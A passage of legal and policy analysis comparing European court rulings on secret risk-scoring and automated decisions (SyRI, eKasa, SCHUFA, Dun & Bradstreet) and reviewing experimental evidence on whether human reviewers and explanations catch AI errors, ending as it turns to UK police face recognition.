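The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that used deep learning, a kind of machine learning whose rules are hard for people to read. The government said it was a simple decision tree that looked for contradictions between existing records, such as a person receiving welfare as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. The government kept the model, the indicators and the data secret because people who knew them could adjust their behaviour, and it gave the judges no way to check its description. Based on what ministers had told parliament, the judges assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but they noted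 that the law would have allowed it.

### How secrecy decided the case

The judges left open whether the law was clear enough to count as a legal basis. Everyone agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and the judges accepted that the need was pressing, since the government estimated welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had produced no results. The judges replied that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights did not require the government to show in advance that the system was effective.

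Counting the full billion euros was generous to the government. Under Lord Reed's version of the test, an aim counts only to the extent that the measure would advance it. The billion euros was the size of the whole problem, and nobody had shown how much of it SyRI would recover.

The government lost at the balancing step. The law gave no information about which facts could justify suspicion, what type of algorithm the model used, or how the inspectorate had validated it. The judges therefore found it hard to see how anyone could contest a risk report. Even people with no report against them had no way to know whether the government had handled their data properly.

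The secrecy also made it impossible to check for discrimination. The government confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The judges did not think this was disproportionate in itself. But because SyRI used so much data along with risk profiles, it might unintentionally link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and the judges could not tell from the law whether anyone had dealt with that risk.

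The analysts checked the flagged files for people whom the model had wrongly included or missed, which sounds like the caseworker's review in the invented office. The Dutch judges considered this insufficient because the analysts' method of making the final selection was also secret, and the people concerned never heard about the outcome. Before counting the caseworker's review in the office's favor, the judges would probably want to know how the caseworker decides and whether anyone outside the office can check.

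They also found that nobody independent reviewed a project as a whole before the minister approved it. Each public body judged whether its own data was necessary, so no one had to consider whether the combined files revealed too much. A national steering group advised the minister, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and the minister could ignore the advice. The government had not carried out a privacy impact assessment for each project, although it had launched only five since 2015.

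When they assessed the harm, the Hague judges counted the missing information against the government, which had chosen not to provide it. The government therefore could not benefit from the lack of information the way a deployer can under Alexy's weight formula. The judges did not do the same with the missing evidence about SyRI's results, although its absence might have made SyRI fail the suitability test.

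The ruling doesn't establish how much transparency would have been enough. The judges wrote that the law lacked insight into the model, "or at least" other legal safeguards to compensate. A law that kept the model secret but provided for a strong independent inspector might therefore have passed, and the government was free to try again with a better law. The judges also refused to order the government to publish the models from two past projects, because the claimants could ask an administrative court for them. They left in force the separate provision that lets public bodies exchange data.

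### Slovak till receipts

Businesses in Slovakia must use a system called eKasa to send every receipt to a central tax database as they issue it. Tax officials linked the receipts with other data to work out which businesses were most likely to break the rules, and used the resulting list to choose whom to inspect. On 10 November 2021 the country's Constitutional Court ruled that this scoring had no legal basis. *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making*, a commentary, reproduces the main passages of the ruling in translation.

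The law on receipts did not mention risk scoring, and the judges held that a "silent law" could not authorise it. Officials had treated the system as a management decision, but the judges held that such a system needs a public debate and a vote in parliament. They also held that an automated assessment based on personal data interferes with a person's rights even if nothing happens to her afterwards. It made no difference that tax officials, not the software, chose whom to inspect, because the judges expected that officials would often fail to question the software's results.

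The Slovak judges had no details of how the scoring worked, but they did not need any because they could tell from the statute that the legal basis was missing. The Hague judges, by contrast, had to decide what to infer from the government's silence about its model. The requirement for a legal basis is therefore useful to claimants who face a secret system.

It also means that everything they wrote about proportionality and oversight was guidance for parliament, much like the German judges' paragraph on police data, though more detailed. Parliament must consider whether each use is proportionate, especially when a system assesses everyone rather than a limited group of suspects. Saving public money does not by itself justify automation. The hypothetical office would have to show that its scoring catches significant fraud, not just that it reduces payroll.

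*The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making* describes three kinds of safeguard that the judges expected parliament to provide, with stronger safeguards where the risk is greater.

Transparency means that people can find out whether an automated system is assessing them, to what extent, and with what consequences. A public register or an individual notice might tell them. An authority that buys its software must secure access to the necessary information when it signs the contract, because it cannot withhold that information by citing the supplier's trade secrets.

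Protecting individuals requires an effective way to correct mistakes. The judges left the choice of method to parliament and mentioned a right of appeal, correction of the input data, and access to the logic of the decision. Which methods are effective depends on the kind of system and its risk.

Collective supervision means that independent people examine the system as a whole, before and after launch, through audits, checks on samples of decisions, and statistics. The authority must keep logs for them and be able to show that its staff know the system's weaknesses. The supervisors need the money and power to get mistakes fixed, and as a last resort someone must be able to order the authority to stop using the system in its faulty form. The judges thought data protection law was not enough for this because it relies on individuals to complain, and an individual should not have to keep correcting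 a public authority's systematic faults through her own case.

The judges added that this supervision has to go deeper for more complex systems, but they gave no scale. Complexity is an imperfect guide, because a one-line rule that stops the payments of everyone who misses a letter can do far more harm than a complicated model that decides who receives a leaflet. The principle makes more sense as a point about detecting faults, since auditors can find the fault in a one-line rule by reading it but have to test a complex model on many cases to learn what it gets wrong.

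Jančát (2025) writes in *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States* that the Constitutional Court also found no legal basis for AIS-R, a machine-learning system that the Slovak tax administration uses to estimate the risk of VAT fraud. But Jančát cites only the eKasa judgment for this, so it is unclear whether the court has ruled on AIS-R separately. If no statute authorises the scoring, the eKasa reasoning would apply to AIS-R even without a separate ruling.

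### French algorithms that decide alone

In 2018, the French parliament passed a law allowing public authorities to base decisions about individuals on an algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, arguing that officials would stop judging each person's circumstances. They also objected that a self-learning algorithm can change its own rules, so officials would no longer know which rules they had applied.

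The Council upheld the law. It reasoned that the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria set in advance by the authority, so officials were not handing over their power to make rules. It also relied on the law's conditions for using an algorithm. The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main characteristics to anyone who asks. People must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

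The law also required the authority to keep control of the algorithm and its changes, so that it could explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it had processed their case. The explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, said this would stop officials from taking automatic decisions with algorithms, such as deep learning, that they no longer controlled and could not explain. The Council set a narrower limit, under which an authority may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and approval. As under the EU's air passenger ruling, authorities can still use a fixed model, even one built by deep learning, if officials approve each new version and can explain its results.

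The French conditions don't require weighing a system's efficiency gains against its harm, because they are yes-or-no questions, such as whether an algorithm can rewrite its rules without approval. The Council did use a proportionality test elsewhere in the same decision, for rules about criminal records.

The Council was also stricter about secrecy than the judges in The Hague. An authority may not let an algorithm decide alone if disclosing how it works would harm a protected interest, such as national security or the detection of offences. A French office that wanted to keep its fraud model secret would have to involve a person in each decision.

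The law requires human review only when someone appeals. Suppose the invented benefits office stopped payments automatically for all 2,000 people it flagged, and one in ten appealed. A caseworker would read 200 files in 100 hours, instead of all 2,000 in 1,000 hours. Since 1,500 of the flags are wrong, at least 1,300 wrong decisions would stand without anyone reading the file. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people with a good case appeal, and the Council had no figures on that.

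### When a score is a decision

An individual claimant in the EU can often rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, the person must be able to involve a human, give their own view and contest the decision.

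This protection would do little if companies could avoid it by having one calculate a score and another make the decision. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the judgment, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions. On that view, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

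The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The hypothetical office can use this as a rough test of its own review. Its caseworker reads all 2,000 flags and cancels 750 visits, so she follows the software 62.5 per cent of the time, well short of "almost all cases". If she cancelled only 40 visits, she would follow it 98 per cent of the time, and a court might then treat the flag as the decision, as long as it considered a home visit significant enough. The Hague judges thought that even a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, although they did not decide whether it was an automated decision under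 the GDPR.

A high rate of agreement with the software doesn't prove that the caseworker is careless. If the software were nearly always right, a careful caseworker would nearly always agree with it, while one who cancelled every third visit at random would look independent. The judges did not say how a court should distinguish careful review from careless review, or how much influence a score must have to count as a decision when the person who uses it sometimes disagrees.

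The judges reached this result by interpreting one word in a fixed rule, not by weighing anyone's interests. Under their interpretation, if one of the exceptions applies, whoever produces the score must use sound statistical methods, keep the risk of mistakes low, prevent discrimination and give people the right to involve a human. If no exception applies, the scoring is illegal. The law firm Michalsons explains that the case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law provides an exception. That court had already expressed doubts, because the German statute regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies create them.

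### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. When CK asked how it had reached this result, the firm said only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had complied, although the firm had told her nothing more, and CK sued again.

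By then, the information the firm had given CK appeared to be inaccurate as well as insufficient. The score it had sent her showed very good credit standing, but its actual assessment had led to the refusal. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the firm should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the firm should list other scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

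In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the court held to mean the procedure and principles the firm actually applied. It reasoned that nobody can contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

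The judges also said that the firm's explanation must let CK understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because she could not follow either. The firm can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with a different address. The firm must also explain why the assessment it sent her differed from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

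The explanation here is limited by what the reader can understand, not by the deployer's costs. Even if the firm could send the formula for free, it would not help CK understand the decision. A regulator or a court can make better use of the formula, and they get access to more information.

When a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests case by case, under the principle of proportionality, and decides how much the person may see, but it may not withhold everything. Austria had a law that generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. The judges ruled that the law could not apply, because a member state may not fix the result of the weighing in advance.

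The ruling is awkward for supporters of fixed categories, since the Austrian rule it rejected was one. The other half of the ruling may give more support to critics of weighing. The judges took it as given that this was an automated decision under Article 22, and the right to an explanation followed without any inquiry into how much CK had lost. Over a contract worth 10 euros a month, an official using the weight formula could easily have graded the harm as light and decided that no explanation was necessary. The court required a proportionality test only for the firm's reasons for secrecy.

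### Reasons for refusing to explain

Five months before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest* (Warthon, 2024) examined two reasons public authorities have for withholding information. The first is that people who know how a system works will game it, as when protesters choose masks or make-up that defeat face recognition. The second is that answering requests takes up officials' time and delays other work.

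Under Article 23 of the GDPR, an authority may restrict a person's data protection rights only if a law allows the restriction, the restriction respects the essence of the right, and it is necessary and proportionate. Warthon argues that the authority must prove that it meets each condition, and may not simply assert that disclosure would help fraudsters. A claim that requests are excessive also needs evidence, and the European Data Protection Board does not accept cost to the public budget as a sufficient reason for a restriction.

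At the necessity step, there are several milder alternatives to refusing all disclosure. The authority can black out the sensitive parts, ask the recipient to sign a non-disclosure agreement, or let a trusted third party check the system's accuracy and lawfulness. The Dutch government offered none of these for SyRI. It could at least have shown the model to the judges, which is roughly what EU law now expects of a firm that cites trade secrets as its reason for not explaining an automated decision.

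At the balancing step, Warthon uses earlier EU judgments to list the relevant factors, including the importance of the right, the seriousness of the restriction and the sensitivity of the data. One of these judgments, *Rijkeboer* (2009), is about how long to keep records. A man asked the city of Rotterdam who had received his personal data over the previous two years, but the city had deleted this information for all but the last year. The EU judges accepted that keeping such records for a long time can be too great a burden. But they found that the one-year limit did not strike a fair balance, because the city kept the basic data about him for much longer. By the same reasoning, an office that kept claimants' AI scores for five years but the system's logs for only six months could find the difference hard to defend.

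The argument that disclosure helps people game a system is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. If the invented office told claimants that it compares their rent with the figure their landlord reports, a dishonest claimant could ask the landlord to report the same false figure. If the score depends on a claimant's age or country of birth, disclosure gives her almost nothing to exploit, because she can't change either. Such factors are also the most likely to involve discrimination, so an authority has the weakest case for hiding the factors that most need checking. Warthon notes that some officials may want secrecy to conceal a badly designed system.

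An authority can meet this burden of proof only if it knows how its system works, and often only the supplier does. Warthon points out that the GDPR puts the duty to explain on whoever controls the data processing and leaves suppliers to be bound by contract. A small public body may have little bargaining power against a large technology company, and enforcing a contract in court is slow. The provider's instructions under the AI Act should help, but they may not explain an individual claimant's score. The Slovak judges said an authority should settle this when it buys the system. An authority that has already signed a poor contract may be unable to prove that its secrecy is necessary or that its scores are sound.

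The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. A decision can fall outside it if a caseworker has real influence over the result, so adding human review may weaken a claimant's right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act reduces this problem for high-risk systems because it also covers decisions a person makes based on the system's output.

### What decided each case

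| Case | What decided it | Oversight the judges required or relied on | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Constitutional Council (2018) | Conditions attached to a law that allowed automated decisions | Notice, explanation, a fresh decision on appeal; no algorithm that rewrites its own rules without approval may decide alone | How thoroughly officials must check a change before they approve it |
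| SyRI, Netherlands (2020) | Balancing | Insight into the risk model, or safeguards that make up for its absence; independent review before each project | How much disclosure is enough |
| eKasa, Slovakia (2021) | No legal basis | As guidance only: notice, remedies, and independent supervision before and after launch | Whether the scoring would be proportionate with a proper law |
| SCHUFA, EU (2023) | The meaning of "decision" in the GDPR | Human intervention and a right to contest the result, if an exception allows the scoring at all | How much influence turns a score into a decision |
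| Dun & Bradstreet, EU (2025) | The meaning of "meaningful information" in the GDPR | An explanation that the person can understand; disclosure of claimed secrets to an authority or court | How a court should weigh a particular trade secret |

Balancing decided only one of the five cases. In the two EU cases, the judges derived specific duties from the wording of a regulation, which supports the view that fixed rules give more certainty than a general test. But the EU legislature had already written the rules on automated decisions when those claimants went to court. The Dutch judges had to rely mostly on a general right to private life, which they interpreted in light of data protection principles, and they could still identify what the law lacked.

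The judges in these five cases considered whether a person could understand and contest a result, which they could assess from the legal rules and the correspondence. None of them tried to work out what one more safeguard would achieve, although the US Supreme Court had done this in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The judges in the SyRI case could hardly have done so, because they had no count of how many risk reports were wrong. None of the five cases was decided on evidence about whether human reviewers catch a system's mistakes.

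The judges also differed over who should find the mistakes. The French and EU rules depend heavily on people noticing a problem and complaining, while the Slovak judges wanted independent supervisors to look for faults without waiting for complaints. People assessed by these systems often have little information that would help them spot a mistake. A Dutch resident might never have known that the register held a risk report on them. CK had an unusual advantage because the company that had lost her the contract also sent her a score indicating very good credit.

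## Whether human review and explanations reduce harm

The judges who required human review mostly assumed that a competent reviewer will notice when a system's output is wrong, and deployers who cite review to justify their systems assume the same. Review that catches no errors fails the suitability step, so it can't make a deployment proportionate.

In 2022 Ben Green published a review of 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) summarises the criticism that little evidence showed people and systems reliably deciding better together than either does alone. Green wanted governments to have evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do it. Larger experiments since then, many of them with professionals, mostly support Green's worry, but review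 has worked in some settings.

### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Researchers usually test human review by giving people advice with planted mistakes and counting how many they notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a well-known example from 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product some credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

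A hospital deciding whether to buy such a product should worry about the size of that fall. A hospital that already uses it and wants its radiologists' checks to count as a safeguard should look only at the lower figure, which is the share of the software's wrong suggestions that radiologists corrected. Even the least experienced radiologists corrected one in five, and the software alone would have corrected none.

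Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger test with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas figures against the company-report tables that an AI had supposedly read them from. The researchers had written the figures, so they knew which were wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives the result of another planted-error study, in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients.

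| Reviewers and task | Kind of mistake | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, mammograms | Wrong suggested category | 20% (inexperienced), 25% (moderately experienced), 46% (very experienced) |
| Online workers, emissions tables | Mistyped or invented figure | 82% |
| Online workers, emissions tables | Real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Online workers, emissions tables | Figure that breaks the counting rules | 31% |
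| Physicians, AI-drafted messages | Factual errors and omissions | About a quarter to a third of each |

The online workers were good at catching mistakes they could find by comparing two numbers, but poor at catching mistakes that took some understanding to spot, even though the counting rules were at the bottom of every screen. They also rejected correct figures. For one table, only 21 per cent accepted a correct figure, because recognising it as correct took specialist knowledge.

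Training doesn't seem to stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group chose the right diagnosis in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the first group was right on about 62 per cent of the altered ones. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether these physicians would have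 done better alone.

A second AI system may not be a better reviewer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested language models as checkers of clinical notes and found them especially bad at noticing what a note had left out. None of the five kinds of remedy tested, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, made the models reliable enough to check individual notes.

### Reviewers who overrule the wrong things

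The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether human reviewers correct discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or played a game that tested whether they repaid money, and the professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

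About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got them from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

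The professionals gave both systems the same weight, so the warning made no visible difference. Professionals who chose without a system tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into discrimination against women. Neither system removed the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

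These people often rejected the system's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. In other experiments, people followed AI advice much more often. *BiasLab* (2026) cites one in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. The difference may be because the European professionals had to state their own preferences before they saw any applicants, but the study didn't test this.

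The judges in the SCHUFA case did not say how to tell careful review from careless review, and counting disagreements does not distinguish them. A reviewer who follows the system 55 per cent of the time looks very independent, yet the generic system's bias still reached the final choices. The more important measure is whether reviewers disagree in the right cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, call this trust calibration, which means matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

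### What explanations do to a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer who can see a system's reasoning ought to find it easier to spot a bad result. The best evidence for this comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from the language model GPT-4 as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. Radiologists with the step-by-step account were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those with the bare diagnosis. Neither the bare diagnosis nor the ranked list gave a statistically clear gain over having no AI.

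When the ranked list's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for the bare diagnosis and about 30 per cent for the step-by-step account. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but these figures only weakly support that, because doctors who saw the full reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw none. Part of the step-by-step account's advantage may come from the model's accuracy, which was 80 per cent when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it gave a bare diagnosis. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. That restriction also removed the cases where the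 format could matter most.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often, mostly when it was wrong, and hardly changed their accuracy. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians made worse choices of antidepressant when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, that biased suggestions removed much of the gain, and that showing the model's reasoning didn't restore it. DHInsights reports a *Nature Medicine* study on skin lesions in which confident AI explanations easily swayed people without medical training.

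So providing an explanation isn't enough to count as a safeguard. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals a prediction and its explanation one after the other to separate their effects, and concludes that the right kind of support depends on the task. An explanation format that helps with reviewing scans, for example, may not help with reviewing loan files.

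All these experiments tested explanations for the person who reviews or uses the advice. An explanation for the person affected works differently, because that person often knows something the reviewer doesn't. A loan applicant who reads that the lender counted a debt she has already repaid can spot the mistake, however persuasive the wording is. None of these studies measured how many mistakes people find this way, which a deployer who relies on explanation letters to reduce harm needs to know.

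### When review helps

In some trials, human review worked as lawmakers hope. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of its responses but caught most of them, and the cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students with an AI system made more accurate diagnoses than students without it or the system alone. The comparison with the system alone is the one that matters for a safeguard, and according to the study, researchers have rarely demonstrated a gain over the system alone.

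Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and how to avert it, control over her own actions (including the ability to stay attentive), and the intention to reduce the risk. A reviewer can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, and two public programmes failed nearly all of them.

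Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could overrule it, but according to the EDPS, they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited doing so. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data. Staff could check debt notices before they went out, but many sent them without a proper review because management set targets for the number of notices.

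These cases strongly support giving reviewers small caseloads and real authority. The experimental evidence on review time is less clear. In Beck and colleagues' raw data, workers who spent longer were no more accurate. After adjustment for workers' age, attitudes and other characteristics, more time was associated with both higher accuracy and more rejections of correct figures. Extra time probably helps only if reviewers have independent information to check the output against, and not if they see only a score.

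When Beck and colleagues required workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one from the AI, the workers rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. An office that demands written reasons only from reviewers who disagree with the system should expect less disagreement. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, though it was only 75 pence. Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than the correction requirement or the bonus. Sceptical workers missed fewer mistakes than those who liked AI, which suggests that an office shouldn't choose the system's keenest supporters as reviewers.

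Another way to make caseloads manageable is to send people only the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person picks from the set. For certain tasks this gave more accurate decisions. The method depends on the system correctly identifying uncertain cases. The EDPS warns that deployers often assume systems can do this without good reason, because systems can encounter situations their developers did not foresee.

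### Checklists and measured performance

A regulator can check whether oversight works by inspecting the arrangements or testing the results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes both. An inspector with a checklist asks whether the reviewer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. This is easy, but the Pakistani physicians and the European professionals would probably have passed the first two checks. Testing means having reviewers work with the system for a set period and recording whether they detect its bad outputs and overrule them correctly. This measures oversight directly, but it requires people who can design experiments, and the result may not hold in another office or after a software update.

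Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with a performance test, which would be used whenever the checklist leaves doubt. They are most concerned that without a concrete standard, almost any arrangement could pass, because a deployer can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. Small businesses would struggle to know whether they comply, since they can't afford specialists to tell them.

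Measuring automation bias also requires a correct answer to compare the reviewer's decision with. A planted typing mistake provides one, but a hiring decision often doesn't, because there are several definitions of fairness and they can't all be met at once. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether a deployer's reviewer would be bound by the provider's definition. If the standard shifts, it is hard to tell whether a reviewer deferred too much to the system or simply agreed with it. They think expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias in a legal dispute.

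Deployers should still measure what they can. Matching the wrong person's records is a factual error, so a tax office can add known mismatches to its reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch.

### How much credit review earns

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, start from *Puttaswamy* (2017), in which the Indian Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and subjected state interference with it to a proportionality test. They argue that when an institution defends a measure with a benefit that depends on an AI system's inference about people, the balancing step should count that benefit only as far as evidence supports the inference for the proposed use. The same rule should apply to safeguards, because the protection they offer is also a claimed benefit. Human review should then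 lower the assessed severity of an intrusion only by the measured reduction in harm.

The rule makes a practical difference under Alexy's weight formula. Suppose a system's intrusion is serious (4) without review and its benefit is moderate (2), with equal abstract weights and reliable evidence. If Alexy's grades are treated as quantities and the harm comes from wrong outputs, reviewers who catch 30 per cent of them reduce the intrusion to 4 × 0.7, or 2.8. The result is 2.8/2, or 1.4, and the right still prevails. The minimum catch rate for a lawful system is:

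Minimum catch rate = 1 − (benefit ÷ intrusion without review)

In this example, the minimum is 1 − 2/4, or 50 per cent. The hypothetical benefits office reached a stalemate only because the example assumed that its caseworker would prevent half of the wrong visits. If the evidence for the benefit is merely plausible, the benefit falls to 1 and the minimum rises to 75 per cent. Of the reviewers in the table above, only the workers comparing two numbers did that well.

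No court would calculate like this, because Alexy's grades stand for judgements and a court would also consider how serious each remaining mistake is. The formula also ignores correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones, which would have to be subtracted from the benefit of review. But the arithmetic makes it harder to claim that review reduces a serious intrusion to a moderate one without stating how much of the harm it removes. Canada's questionnaire allows roughly that kind of claim, because it applies a fixed discount for the precautions a department reports.

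A successful trial elsewhere isn't enough either. Mukundan and colleagues point out that it supports only the combination of model, staff and working conditions tested, and only for the outcome measured. Cardiologists caught most of AMIE's fabrications, but that is little evidence that a clerk who clears a hundred files a day would catch an AI's errors. A trial in which AI summaries saved doctors time would not establish that the summaries were safe.

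Courts have not gone this far. The suitability step asks only for some contribution, so review that catches one mistake in five passes it, and the judges in the air passenger and SyRI cases did not ask for measured catch rates. But a deployer can measure its reviewers before full deployment by running the system on old files whose outcomes it already knows, or by starting with a use where mistakes do little harm. It shouldn't get full credit for human review on the first day in return for a promise to check later whether the review works.

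### What error rates leave out

Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes besides catching mistakes. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) connects it with two other aims. Review makes somebody answerable for a decision, because a person, unlike an AI system, can justify it and bear liability for it. Review also leaves room for empathy. A teacher who sees a student's marks fall may find out that the student is caring for younger siblings, and extend a deadline that a grading system would have enforced. A person who contests a decision also needs somebody who can listen and change it. These aims would matter even if the system made fewer mistakes than the reviewer.

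This is a good argument for having a person involved, but it doesn't justify review that fails because the reviewer lacks power, time or information. Sterz and colleagues argue that their first three conditions are also conditions for moral responsibility. A Polish adviser whose manager had prohibited overruling the algorithm could not fairly be blamed for its choices, and a clerk with a hundred files to clear won't learn that anyone is caring for siblings. Corrêa and colleagues themselves find that the AI Act only partly supports the aims they describe, because it says little about how organisations should arrange oversight or how long a review should last.

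The reply does show that review can be worthwhile even when it catches few errors. Suppose a reviewer has the whole file, speaks to the person, could change the result, and agrees with the system every time. She has prevented no errors, but the person has had a hearing, and a court could reasonably treat the intrusion as less severe for that reason. A deployer relying on this argument should have to show that a hearing took place, including how long the reviewer spent, whether the person could present their case, and whether reviewers in that role have ever been free to reject the system's result.

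## When police, regulators and companies apply the test themselves

Judges see very few decisions about oversight. London's Metropolitan Police used live face recognition 130 times between September 2024 and May 2025, according to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), and each time an officer had to decide beforehand that the deployment was proportionate. If the proportionality test is to settle how much oversight a system needs, officials like these must be able to use it, and two of them given the same file should reach roughly the same answer. British face recognition is a good case for checking this, because the police have written the test into their own rules and courts have examined the technology twice.

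The police park a van with cameras in a public place, or mount cameras on the street. Software turns each passing face into a set of numbers and compares it with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, the software alerts an officer, who looks at both pictures and decides whether to approach the person. If not, the software deletes the numbers immediately.

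### What went wrong in Cardiff

Edward Bridges complained that South Wales Police had scanned his face on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. He lost in the lower court but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal (*R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, 2020). Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), a commentary by barristers, called this a narrow victory.

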